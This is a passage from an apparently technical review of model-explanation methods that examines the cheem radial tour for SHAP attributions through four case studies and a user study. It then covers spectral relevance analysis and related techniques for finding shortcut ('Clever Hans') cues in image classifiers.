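Outside such experiments, an analyst has no withheld groups to check against and often starts from single observations that the model got wrong. Spyrison and colleagues designed cheem for this situation and demonstrate it with random forests fitted to four data sets.

| Data | Rows | Predictors | Observation studied | Compared with |
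|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 333 | 4 | 243, a Gentoo predicted to be a Chinstrap | 169, a correctly classified Gentoo |
| Chocolates | 88 | 10 | 22, a dark chocolate predicted to be milk | 7, a correctly classified dark chocolate |
| Chocolates | 88 | 10 | 84, a milk chocolate predicted to be dark | 71, a correctly classified milk chocolate |
| Footballers' wages | 5,000 | 9 | Lionel Messi, a forward | Virgil van Dijk, a defender |
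| House prices | 338 | 9 | 74, an undervalued house | An accurately predicted house with a similar predicted price |

### From a point in the plot to a projection

Once the analyst has picked a badly predicted observation and a well-predicted neighbour, cheem divides the first one's attribution vector $\phi(x^*)$ by its length, so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The result serves as the set of coefficients for a one-dimensional view of the data, the *attribution projection*. It places observation $i$ at

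$$z_i=\sum_j a_jx_{ij},\qquad a_j=\frac{\phi_j(x^*)}{\lVert\phi(x^*)\rVert},$$

where the $x_{ij}$ are the rescaled predictor values. For a classification, cheem draws a density curve of these positions for each class and marks the two chosen observations with vertical lines. For a numerical response, it plots the observed values and the residuals against $z_i$. Next to this, a line plot shows the normalised attributions of all observations, one line per observation, so the analyst can see where the chosen one is unusual.

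The radial tour then changes the coefficient of one predictor, $k$, to a new value $t$. The squares must still add up to 1, so all the other coefficients grow or shrink by a common factor:

$$a_j(t)=a_j\sqrt{\frac{1-t^2}{1-a_k^2}}\qquad(j\ne k).$$

The animation raises the chosen coefficient to its full size, lowers it to zero and returns it to its starting value, without changing its sign. At full size, all other coefficients are zero and the frame is an ordinary plot of predictor $k$. At zero, it shows the projection without that predictor. If two groups move closer together as the coefficient falls to zero, the predictor was helping to separate them. In Cook's penguin example, removing bill depth from a projection narrows the gap between Gentoos and the other species, while removing bill length, which had a small coefficient, leaves the gap unchanged.

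According to *Cheem tour; 1D manual tour on the selected attribution*, the program also recentres and rescales the positions within each frame by default. An observation's position on the axis is therefore meaningful only relative to the others.

The forest supplies the starting coefficients, but the program doesn't run it again during the tour. Spyrison and colleagues liken the tour to a *ceteris paribus* profile, in which the analyst varies one predictor, keeps the others fixed and records the model's predictions. The resemblance is loose because the tour changes a predictor's weight in the picture while leaving all measurements and predictions the same.

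### The Gentoo with short flippers

In the penguin example, the attribution panel separated the species better than the data panel, as Spyrison and colleagues had expected. They chose penguin 243 from the panel of observed and predicted classes, which showed a few errors. Such errors are rare in these data. Cook fitted a separate forest of 1,000 trees, and its out-of-bag predictions were wrong for 8 of the 333 penguins, including only one of the 119 Gentoos.

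The largest attributions of penguin 243 were for bill length and bill depth. It looked like an ordinary Gentoo in its attribution projection, and varying the coefficients of the two bill measurements revealed nothing unusual. Spyrison and colleagues tried flipper length third, and as its coefficient grew, the penguin moved into the range of the Chinstraps. They then plotted flipper length against bill length and found that this penguin has unusually short flippers for a Gentoo and lies closer to the Chinstraps.

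The search took three attempts because it began with the largest attributions. To explain why penguin 243's prediction differed from those of other Gentoos, the analyst needs the differences between their attributions. Long flippers push the predictions of most Gentoos towards Gentoo. Penguin 243 lacks this push, so its attribution for flipper length is small, and someone who ranks its attributions by size will reach flippers late. The documentation of cheem now recommends varying the predictor with the largest difference between the two observations. In the comparison with penguin 169, the package's vignette reports a large gap for flipper length, which is visible in the line plot before the tour begins.

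Subtracting one attribution vector from the other without normalising them would be simpler still. By the sum rule, the differences add up exactly to the difference between the two predictions. Normalising discards this information because it scales both vectors to length one. If the forest predicts the codes 1, 2 and 3, as in the vignette's penguin example, the average prediction is about 1.92, because the data contain 146 Adélies, 68 Chinstraps and 119 Gentoos. Before normalisation, the attributions of a clear Gentoo then add up to about 1.08, and those of a penguin predicted to be a Chinstrap add up to between −0.42 and 0.58.

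An analyst could also have suspected the flippers without any local explanation, by looking up the flipper length of the misclassified Gentoo. In Cook's forest, flipper length was the most important of the four predictors for recognising Gentoos, followed by bill depth. The scatterplot makes the penguin case the best supported of the four cases, but it describes the data, not the forest. A direct test would be to give penguin 243 the flipper length of a typical Gentoo, keep its other measurements the same and see whether the forest's prediction changes. Spyrison and colleagues don't report doing this.

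### Two misclassified chocolates

The chocolate data come from nutrition labels, with amounts per 100 grams. Both panels of the paired plot showed a clear difference between milk and dark chocolate, with some confusion between the two types.

Chocolate 22 is dark, but the forest predicted milk. Its largest attributions were for fibre, sugar and calories, and the coefficient for fibre had the opposite sign to the other two. The starting attribution projection separated most dark chocolates from most milk chocolates and placed chocolate 22 among the dark ones, so it did not explain the error. When Spyrison and colleagues reduced the coefficient of sugar to zero, fibre contributed most of the projection and chocolate 22 moved towards the milk chocolates. They explain that it is one of the few dark chocolates without fibre.

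The line plot had already shown that chocolate 22 differed from chocolate 7 mainly in its attribution for fibre, so the analyst only has to look up the fibre content. The tour also made it clear that chocolate 22 resembles dark chocolate in one respect and milk chocolate in another, by removing sugar from a starting projection that had combined it with fibre.

Chocolate 84 is a milk chocolate that the forest misclassified as dark, the opposite of the error for chocolate 22. *Exploring Local Explanations of Nonlinear Models Using the Radial tour*, the thesis version of the case studies, notes that the two chocolates are far apart in the attribution panel and infers that the attributions behind the two errors differ. The line plot supports this inference. Fibre had a large attribution for chocolate 22 but a very small one for chocolate 84, whose large attributions were for total fat and calories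 from fat. However, the forest predicted milk for chocolate 22 and dark for chocolate 84, so the sum rule already requires some distance between their attributions.

The attributions of chocolate 84 for sodium and fibre were close to zero, while other milk chocolates had large ones. Spyrison and colleagues increased the coefficient of sodium, which moved chocolate 84 towards the milk chocolates, and concluded that the forest had not adequately used its sodium content. Later they attribute the error to the chocolate's "lowish" sodium. Both observations could be right if chocolate 84 contains less sodium than most milk chocolates but more than most dark ones. In that case, the forest did use sodium, but an intermediate value contributed little to the prediction in either direction. A plot of sodium content for the two types, with chocolate 84 marked, would show whether its value is intermediate.

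### Does the projection point where the prediction rises?

The thesis chapter warns that SHAP values don't describe the local slope of the model's surface, but its instructions for numerical responses treat the attribution projection as a local linear approximation, which in effect describes that slope. The paper defends SHAP values as a good starting place that can mislead, and uses the tour to check them.

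This starting place can be poor even for a linear model. Suppose a score for milk chocolate equals sugar minus fibre, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. A typical milk chocolate has sugar +1 and fibre −1, and a typical dark chocolate has the reverse. Attributions are contributions, not slopes, so the coefficients of the projection depend on which chocolate the analyst picks.

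| Chosen chocolate | Sugar | Fibre | Score | Attributions (sugar, fibre) | Position of typical milk | Position of typical dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical milk | 1 | −1 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Typical dark | −1 | 1 | −2 | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Low in both | −1 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 1) | −1.41 | 1.41 |

The typical milk chocolate gets positive attributions for both its high sugar and its low fibre. Its attribution projection therefore adds sugar and fibre, whereas the model subtracts one from the other. The projection is at right angles to the direction in which the model's score rises, so it puts the two types of chocolate at the same point, although the model separates them perfectly.

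For the chocolate that is low in both, the projection happens to lie exactly along the model's direction, but mirrored. This may be why the projection for chocolate 22 separated the two types so well, since its attributions for sugar and fibre also had opposite signs.

The tour can't fully correct a poor starting projection. Starting from the typical milk chocolate's projection, the analyst can raise or lower the coefficient of fibre but can't change its sign, so the tour doesn't reach "sugar minus fibre". The best frames show a single predictor, with the two types 2 units apart, compared with 2.83 units along the model's own direction. So the model may still separate classes that overlap throughout a tour.

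To find a projection along which the prediction rises, an analyst could increase each predictor of the chosen observation slightly and record the change in the prediction. For a forest, the steps must be large enough to cross some thresholds. Dividing the changes in the prediction by the step sizes gives starting coefficients that can replace the attributions, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

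### What Messi would earn as a defender

Unlike in the other cases, the model mispredicted neither footballer. Spyrison and colleagues chose Messi and van Dijk because a forward's wages and a defender's should depend on different skills. The forest used nine skill ratings as predictors and had no information about playing position. It trained on 5,000 players, but the plots show only 500 to avoid clutter.

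The attributions differed as expected. Reaction skills were important for both players, offence and movement for Messi, and defence and power for van Dijk. This result comes from comparing two attribution vectors, not from the paired plot or the tour. Colouring the attribution panel of the paired plot by playing position could answer the broader question of whether forwards and defenders form separate groups in attribution space. This would be another experiment with withheld groups.

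In Messi's attribution projection he is far to the right, which Spyrison and colleagues describe as a view where he has very high predicted wages. But almost any player would be to the right of the average in his own projection. If a linear model gives every skill a positive weight $b_j$, the chosen observation's distance from the average along its own projection is

$$\sum_j a_j(x^*_j-\mu_j)=\frac{1}{\lVert\phi(x^*)\rVert}\sum_j b_j\,(x^*_j-\mu_j)^2,$$

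which can't be negative. A player who is below average in every skill has only negative attributions, so his projection is mirrored and he too ends up on the right, with a low predicted wage. The useful information is in the vertical direction of the scatterplot, where the analyst can see whether observed wages rise from left to right.

Spyrison and colleagues then increased the coefficient of defence, and Messi moved sharply to the left. They conclude that his wage would be much lower if it depended on his defending. But as that coefficient grows, the picture approaches a plain plot of wages against defensive skill, and Messi moves left because he is a poor defender. This would happen with any model, including one whose predicted wages don't depend on defensive skill. The thesis chapter gives a more careful version, in which his predicted wage would be only half as far above the mean if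 his attributions had the values in that frame. However, attributions are outputs of the forest, so they can't be changed without changing the player or the model.

They also found that when either offence or reaction leaves the projection, the other replaces it and Messi stays on the far right. The arithmetic of the tour guarantees the replacement. Suppose the starting coefficients are 0.7 for offence, 0.7 for reaction and 0.14 for defence. Reducing offence to zero multiplies the others by 1.4, so reaction rises to 0.98 regardless of how the forest uses it. Messi then stays on the right because his reactions are also outstanding.

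There is better evidence that one skill can substitute for another in the forest's predictions. Spyrison and colleagues computed the contributions with the skills revealed in 25 orders, and Messi's reaction skills contributed much less in some orders than in others. In an additive model, the order does not affect marginal SHAP contributions. If they used the marginal version, the variation means that the forest contains an interaction involving reaction skills, and reactions add less to Messi's predicted wage when certain other skills have already been revealed.

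### House 74 and its lot area

For the houses, Spyrison and colleagues again used the paired plot mainly to select two observations. They picked house 74 for its extreme residual, and a second house that had a similar predicted price but was predicted accurately. House 74 had a large attribution for lot area, the size of its plot of land, while the other house had almost none. In the tour, the gap between the two houses closed as the coefficient of lot area fell. They conclude that the forest made too little use of lot area and so undervalued house 74.

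The attribution can't support this conclusion. A large attribution means that lot area changed the predicted price of house 74 a lot. If it raised the prediction, which seems to be the argument's premise, it made the error smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the house sold for 250,000 dollars and the forest predicted 200,000, of which lot area contributed 30,000. The average prediction and the other eight attributions add up to 170,000, so lot area's contribution reduced the shortfall from 80,000 to 50,000.

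Lot area may still have contributed less than it should have. Forests average the prices of similar houses, so they tend to underestimate the price of a house with an exceptionally large plot. But the shortfall could equally come from something that was not in the forest's data. The code in *Interactively Explore Local Explanations with the Radial Tour* (Spyrison, 2025), the manual for cheem, drops the columns for fireplaces, decks and swimming pools when it prepares these data. An analyst can distinguish the two explanations by plotting the residuals of all 338 houses against lot area. If the forest undervalues most houses with large plots, it underuses lot area. If house 74 is an exception, the cause is probably elsewhere.

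Chocolate 84 had a small attribution for sodium, and Spyrison and colleagues concluded that the forest had not considered sodium enough. House 74 had a large attribution for lot area, and they reached the same conclusion about lot area. Because they made the same diagnosis from opposite findings, the diagnosis doesn't come from the attributions.

The choice of comparison house adds to the difficulty. The two houses have similar predicted prices, so by the sum rule their attributions have similar totals, and house 74's larger attribution for lot area must be offset by smaller attributions for other predictors. The comparison shows that the forest produced similar prices in different ways, but not why one price was wrong. A house with similar predictor values and an accurate prediction would be more useful for explaining the error, and the paper generally recommends such a comparison.

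The direction of the error is also unclear. The paper describes house 74 as undervalued but calls its residual negative, which under cheem's definition (observed minus predicted) would mean that the forest overvalued it. In that case, the large positive contribution from lot area could well be the source of the error, and the remedy would be the opposite one. As the tour reduces the coefficient of lot area, the comparison house moves up in the paper's account but stays where it is in the thesis chapter's. The package includes a forest's predictions and SHAP values for these houses, so readers can check the sign of the residual, although this forest may not be identical to the one in the paper.

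The thesis chapter suggests that boosted trees might avoid such an error, because each new tree is built to correct the errors of the previous ones. The current vignette for cheem fits a boosted model to the same 338 houses, but doesn't report the model's prediction for house 74.

### An experiment with 108 participants

The four cases show what an expert can do with the radial tour, but not whether it helps other people reach correct answers. *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance* (Spyrison, Cook and Marriott, 2023) tested this with 108 people recruited online. All had at least an undergraduate degree, and few were familiar with such plots.

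The participants saw simulated points in coloured clusters. They had up to a minute to tick every predictor that contributed more than average to the separation between two of the clusters. Everyone used three displays, twice each, which gave 648 trials:

- With PCA, they could plot any two of the first four principal components against each other.
- The *grand tour* is an animation through randomly chosen projections. They watched a 15-second clip, up to four times, and had no control over it.
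- With the radial tour, they chose which predictor's contribution to vary.

A circle beside each plot showed how much each predictor contributed to the current view. The data had either four predictors and three clusters or six predictors and four clusters, and the clusters came in three shapes. In some trials a single predictor separated the two clusters, and in others two predictors contributed to the separation, either unevenly or equally. *A Study on the Benefit of a User-Controlled Radial Tour*, the thesis version, adds that each cluster had 140 points and that the order of the displays varied between participants to balance learning effects.

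The score for a trial depended on each predictor's share of the separation. With $p$ predictors, ticking one whose share was $s_j$ added $(s_j-1/p)^2$ if the share was above average and subtracted the same amount if it was below. Unticked predictors counted as zero.

In the easiest condition, the statistical model estimated an average score of 0.10 with PCA. The grand tour added 0.06, which could be chance, and the radial tour added 0.14, with a standard error of 0.04. The radial tour's advantage was smaller when two predictors shared the separation. The perfect scores in the table follow from the scoring rule, assuming the remaining predictors don't differ at all between the two clusters.

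| Separation | Gain of radial tour over PCA | Perfect score, 4 predictors | Perfect score, 6 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one predictor | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Split about 2 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Split equally | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Spyrison and colleagues were surprised that the uneven split removed almost all of the benefit. They suggest that the starting view gave too little weight to the predictor with the smaller share. The scoring rule may be partly responsible, since a display can't raise scores by much when a perfect answer scores only 0.16. That doesn't explain why the gain was larger for the equal split, where perfect scores are even lower, but the difference between 0.02 and 0.08 is small enough to be due to chance.

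The rule also makes the absolute scores hard to interpret. With four predictors and all of the separation on one, ticking every box earns 0.56 minus three penalties of 0.06, or 0.375. This is more than the estimated 0.24 for the radial tour. (Chance differences between the clusters on the other predictors lower all of these figures in the simulated data, so the comparison is only rough.)

Spyrison and colleagues call the gain large, and it is large compared with the effects of cluster shape and number of predictors. But in the model with the display as its only factor, the display accounts for 1.8 per cent of the variance in scores. Adding the differences between participants and between simulated data sets raises the variance explained to 30 per cent, so these differences together mattered far more than the display. In a follow-up survey completed by 84 of the participants, the radial tour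 was the most popular of the three displays.

This is reasonable evidence that steering a projection helps beginners find the predictors that separate two clusters, but much weaker evidence for cheem. The experiment used simulated measurements and did not include a fitted model or attributions. Its radial tour was two-dimensional and started from a neutral view with the predictors spread evenly, whereas cheem's is one-dimensional and starts from an attribution vector, which may point in an unhelpful direction. Most importantly, the participants answered a question about the data, while someone analyzing a misclassified penguin wants to understand the model.

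The low scores with PCA are relevant to the paired plot. Someone who sees two clusters in the attribution panel and wants to know which predictors' attributions separate them has much the same task as these participants, often with more than six columns. An experienced analyst would probably do better than they did, but comparing the clusters' average attributions in a table is safer than reading loadings from a picture.

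### Time and other limits

Spyrison and colleagues took 270 seconds to compute the footballers' attributions with the fast algorithm for trees, or about 0.05 seconds per player. Other kinds of models can take much longer. According to a comment in the manual's code, the 88 chocolates take 30 to 40 seconds with a support vector machine and a general SHAP program, or about 0.4 seconds per chocolate. At that rate, 5,000 players would take over half an hour.

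These times are acceptable for a single plot but add up when an analyst checks that plot. The control with 19 shuffled sets of outcomes would take almost an hour and a half for the footballer data, even with the fast algorithm.

The tour itself takes the analyst time, and Spyrison and colleagues consider it feasible for only a few observations. They recommend checking what it seems to show with additional plots of the original variables. For larger data sets, they suggest displaying a sample of well-predicted observations together with the interesting ones. The attributions still come from the full model, but a sample chosen this way no longer shows how common errors are.

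The last chapter of the thesis, *Conclusion*, lists further limits. The tour changes one coefficient at a time, which is cumbersome with many predictors. All four case studies use random forests and tree SHAP, and the method works only on tables of numbers. The chapter also acknowledges that nobody has compared a cheem analysis with simply reading the local explanations, and proposes a user study in which participants identify which predictors a prediction is sensitive to. The experimenters could find the right answers by changing each predictor and rerunning the model. One group could use the tour, a second only the table of attributions, and a third the ceteris paribus profiles.

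## Grouping heatmaps from image models

Each pixel is a predictor in an image classifier, so an image's attribution vector has one number per pixel. Arranged in the shape of the image and coloured by size, these numbers form a *heatmap* of the areas that contributed to the prediction. Researchers group heatmaps mainly to find *shortcuts*, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the available images but are unrelated to the task. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on one can still have high test accuracy. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

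### Spectral relevance analysis

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced *spectral relevance analysis* for this purpose. The analysis begins with a heatmap for every image of one class, such as "horse", computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used in the dementia study above. This method works backwards from the model's output through the layers and divides each neuron's share of the output among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Each step preserves the total, so the heatmap's pixel values add up to the output, whereas SHAP values add up to the output minus its average.

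The next step shrinks each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by summing the values in each cell. This gives 400 numbers per image, makes images of different shapes comparable and removes the effect of small shifts within a cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.

The program then builds a graph by linking each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with $k=\log n$ for $n$ images. For 300 images that is about 6 neighbours. Let $W$ be the table with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with each image's number of links. The matrix $L=D-W$, the graph's *Laplacian*, has a useful property. If we assign a number $u_i$ to each image, then

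$$u^{\top}Lu=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}(u_i-u_j)^2.$$

An eigenvector of $L$ with a small eigenvalue therefore gives linked images nearly equal numbers. If the graph consists of separate pieces, we can make the sum zero by giving each piece its own number, so $L$ has as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has pieces.

Take five heatmaps, three of which are all linked to each other, while the other two are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with two zeros for the two groups. If we add one link between the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.52, 2.31, 3 and 4.17. The second is no longer zero, but it is still much smaller than the third. Such a jump is an *eigengap*, and the number of eigenvalues before it suggests the number of clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a version of $L$ that adjusts for the number of links per image.)

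A clustering algorithm then groups the images by their values in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Finally, a person looks at images and heatmaps from each cluster to work out what the model responded to.

PCA finds directions of large variance, so it missed the rule that affected 1 per cent of observations in an earlier example. The neighbour graph can give a small group its own eigenvalue near zero if the group has more than $k$ members and they are each other's nearest neighbours. With six neighbours per image, each member of a group of five has at least two links to images outside the group. The graph also discards the distances between clusters, and its eigenvectors have no loadings to show which cells set a cluster apart. Because it uses only neighbours, it can split a continuous cloud by chance, as UMAP can.

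### Horses with a copyright tag

The best-known result comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises local edge patterns in eight areas of the image. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

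The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom, and apparently nobody had noticed this in years of using the benchmark.

The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so for spectral relevance analysis it was a test with a known answer. The analysis found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images:

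- a horse and rider,
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping,
- the tag in portrait-format pictures,
- the tag in landscape-format pictures.

The same analysis of the raw images, and of the network's heatmaps, indicated only one connected group each.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the tag mattered. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The classifier labelled a picture of a sports car as a horse after they added the tag to it. These are single examples, but the classifier also correctly identified a considerably larger share of the horses in test pictures with the tag than in those without it.

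The method also led to a discovery about the neural network that manual inspection had missed. One small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the images. The network needs square images, so the researchers had filled the empty strips at the edges by repeating the border pixels, which produces smooth blue strips when the aeroplane is in the sky.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made the images square in five other ways, and each lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue much less. The network still relied mostly on the aeroplanes, so the strips were not essential. A separate cluster of heatmaps can come from a cue that only adds to the evidence.

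### Phases of an Atari game

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same analysis to neural networks playing two Atari games. They recorded about 95 seconds of each game and clustered the raw frames and the heatmaps separately.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The 931 heatmaps formed two or three clusters. The largest covered the early game, up to about frame 300, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller one covered the end, from about frame 850, when the network had dug a tunnel and was keeping the ball above the wall. The raw frames formed many small clusters, most covering a short stretch of time. Frames a few seconds apart have nearly the same bricks left, and this similarity outweighs any change in strategy. The heatmaps reduce this effect because they give little weight to parts of the screen that hardly affect the chosen action.

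In Video Pinball, the 941 heatmaps formed three main clusters. One contained the early frames, in which the network steered the ball to a target at the top right. The other two came from a single later phase, in which the network repeatedly sent the ball through a target at the top left. Both showed the same strategy, but the ball was high on the screen in one cluster and low in the other.

The researchers compared the heatmaps with raw frames using plots and eigenvalues, and they had already identified the phases by watching the games. They could have measured the size of the advantage by labelling each frame with its phase and computing the AMI for both clusterings.

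### Scoring a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes, but ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a score, $\tau$, for how well its heatmaps separate into clusters. They clustered the heatmaps several times, varying the number of clusters. For each clustering, they looked for directions in the spectral embedding along which the cluster averages were far apart relative to the spread within clusters. The score is the average separation over all the clusterings.

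They first tested it with planted shortcuts. For each of the ten handwritten digits, they coloured a fifth of that digit's images and trained a network on the result. They then coloured all the validation images. A network that relies on the colour should classify most of these images as the digit that had the colour in training.

The score was high for the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and accuracy for each fell below 30 per cent on coloured images, compared with 98 to 99 per cent on uncoloured ones. The score was also high for the digit 1, although the colour caused comparatively little confusion. It was close to zero for the digit 8, but the network mistook many coloured digits for an 8. In this test, which used one network per digit, the score found most of the strong shortcuts but missed the one for 8.

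For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues looked for suspicious cues in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, classes with suspicious cues ranked well ahead of the others. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, the ranking was no better than chance, which they attribute to the small number of suspicious cues there. They consider a high score an excellent indicator, but the random classes are the fairer test because they cover the full range of scores. The result supports using the score to decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't show that a class is free of suspicious cues.

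A high score isn't proof of a shortcut either. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third, which showed bare male torsos, seemed to reflect a shortcut. Someone who knows the subject still has to decide which cues are legitimate.

### Confirming a suspected shortcut

Anders and colleagues tested suspected shortcuts by changing both the images and the model. They cut the cue out of an affected picture, pasted it into every validation image of 100 classes and measured the network's accuracy. They also trained the network for another ten rounds with the cue pasted into training images of all classes, so that it was no longer associated with one class. A control network received the same extra training on unaltered images. If the original network had relied on the cue, the retrained version should classify images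 with the pasted cue better than the control.

| Suspected cue | Class | Advantage of retraining on pasted images |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting pattern | Jigsaw puzzle | Large |
| Chinese characters | Carton | Clear |
| Mannequin head | Stole (a shawl) | Slight |
| Watermark | Garbage truck | Very slight at best |
| Small trading-site watermark | Carton | None visible |
| Rounded picture corners | Stole | Little or none |

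Half of the suspected cues therefore had little effect, although the heatmaps had highlighted the watermark on the garbage trucks. The pasting test shows whether a cue can override the rest of an image. A cue too weak to do so may still help the network recognise garbage trucks, and removing the watermark from pictures of them would show whether it does.

The jigsaw cutting pattern has the largest effect, but it is also the most doubtful example of a shortcut. The pattern makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, so pasting it over a photograph of a dog arguably produces a jigsaw puzzle of a dog. The Chinese characters are a better example because they have nothing to do with cartons.

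In a second version of the experiment, the researchers represented the cue by a direction in one of the network's inner layers. A linear classifier had learned this direction from images with and without the cue. Networks retrained to ignore the direction kept much more of their accuracy when the researchers added it to the validation data. But the test used the same direction as the retraining, so it would succeed even if the direction didn't match the intended cue. This seems to have happened for a coloured pattern on ocarinas, because the heatmaps showed that retraining failed to reduce the relevance of the whole pattern.

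### A test with scarce and unbalanced data

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the method independently under harder conditions. Their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five ways of correcting models that rely on shortcuts, using synthetic and real images with few training examples and a very strong link between the shortcut and the class. They chose these conditions to resemble medical imaging, where data are scarce and nearly all the images of a disease may come from one hospital's scanner.

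Four of the five corrections require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran each of these once with the true labels and once with labels from spectral relevance analysis, in which a person inspects the clusters and labels each one as a whole. They conclude that the analysis works poorly with complex cues and severe imbalance. The fifth correction needs no such labels and improved the models most consistently. It adds altered copies of the training images to remove the link between the shortcut and the class.

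The neighbour graph may be one reason why imbalance causes trouble. If only three horse pictures lack the tag, they can't form a separate piece of a graph in which every image has six neighbours. Yet these few images are the most important ones for a correction, because they show what a horse looks like without the tag. Delzer and Bender also found that validation sets with so few exceptions are unreliable for choosing between models. Still, they know of no broadly suitable alternative for finding the groups, apart from labelling images by hand.

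### The same cue in two places

A column in a table of penguin measurements always holds the same feature, such as flipper length, but the same pixel may show a horse, a hurdle or the sky in different photographs. The attributions of two images are therefore comparable only if the same things appear in the same places.

Suppose a model classifies two images by the same tag, which appears in opposite corners, and each heatmap has all its relevance, one unit, in the single cell containing the tag. The Euclidean distance between the two heatmaps is √2, or about 1.41, while each is 1 unit from a blank heatmap. The two images are therefore further from each other than from an image in which nothing was relevant, even though the model classified both by the same tag.

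PCA has the same difficulty. If the tag appears equally often in ten different cells, the variance divides equally among nine components, and the first two show only 22 per cent of it. A neighbour graph would produce ten clusters, or none if each position has too few images. The horse tag was easy to find partly because it was always near the bottom edge. It still produced two clusters, probably because shrinking portrait and landscape pictures to the same square grid puts the tag in different cells.

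Clustering heatmaps can also group images in which the model relies on different features. A tag in one image and a hoof in the same corner of another can give the same heatmap, because a heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what they depict. The person inspecting a cluster therefore needs the original images as well.

Aligning the images carefully avoids much of the problem. *Evolutionary Design of Interpretable Spatial Descriptors for Structure-Property Relationship Discovery* (Raghavan and Kalinin, 2026) uses microscope images of a ferroelectric material, whose electric polarisation can be switched by a voltage. A neural network predicted the response at one point from a small image patch centred on that point, so each pixel in the patch had a fixed position relative to the measured point.

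Raghavan and Kalinin computed a SHAP map for each patch and applied PCA to the maps. The first five components accounted for 37.4, 6.8, 5.4, 3.9 and 3.0 per cent of the variance, so a plot of the first two would show about 44 per cent. The loadings of the first component were largest near the centre of the patch, while the second had a broader pattern with positive and negative parts. They warn that these signs don't directly correspond to positive and negative contributions.

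They conclude that the predictions depend mainly on the material close to the measured point, and to a lesser extent on the material near the walls between regions of different polarisation. The first component is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because PCA subtracts the mean, so the component shows where attributions *vary* most. The average importance map also peaks in the centre and supports the conclusion more directly.

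Each patch also has a score on each component, and Raghavan and Kalinin plotted these scores at the patches' positions in the original microscope image. The resulting maps show which parts of the material have similar attributions. Raghavan and Kalinin also tested numerically whether combinations of image features vary together with combinations of attributions, which is similar to checking how far the two panels of a paired plot agree. They drew no general conclusion because the results differed so much between parts of the data.

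### Components inside the network

Photographs of everyday objects are hard to align, but using a convolutional network's inner layers can avoid the need to align them. These layers apply the same pattern detectors at every position in the image, so a direction in the space of their activations can represent a watermark wherever it appears.

Ordinary PCA on activations can miss shortcuts. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set and scored each picture by its position along the first principal component of the network's activations. The score separated the patched pictures from the others barely better than chance. It separated them perfectly when the patch was instead on pictures of other objects that the researchers had labelled as aeroplanes. Those pictures were easier to detect because they differed from the real aeroplanes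 in more than the patch.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, replace variance with relevance. Let $a$ be the vector of activations in a layer, and let $c$ contain each neuron's relevance divided by its activation. The relevance that passes through a direction $u$ of length one is $(u^{\top}a)(u^{\top}c)$. *Principal relevant component analysis* finds the direction with the highest average relevance, which is the leading eigenvector of

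$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[ac^{\top}+ca^{\top}\bigr].$$

If $c$ equals $a$, the method becomes PCA without subtracting the mean.

For example, suppose one neuron's activation is 3 or −3 with equal probability and has no effect on the output, while a second neuron's activation is always 1 and equals the output. PCA on the activations picks out the first neuron because it varies, and principal relevant component analysis picks out the second because the output depends on it. PCA on the attributions would find no variation, because every image has an attribution of 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The attribution panel of a paired plot shows how observations differ, whereas the first relevant component shows what the model relies on for the class in general.

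To test the components, Chormai and colleagues made heatmaps from only the relevance that passes through a single direction. They deleted patches of the image, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the class score fell. Lower values in the table mean the score fell faster, so the heatmap is better. VGG16, NFNet and ResNet18 are image networks, and LRP stands for layer-wise relevance propagation.

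| Directions kept | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley values | NFNet, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| One random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| First principal component | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First relevant component | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

The relevant component had the best value of any single direction in every case, though for ResNet18 its lead over PCA was well within the margin of error. For NFNet, the first principal component was worse than a random direction, so the activations that vary most are apparently not the ones this network uses for its decisions.

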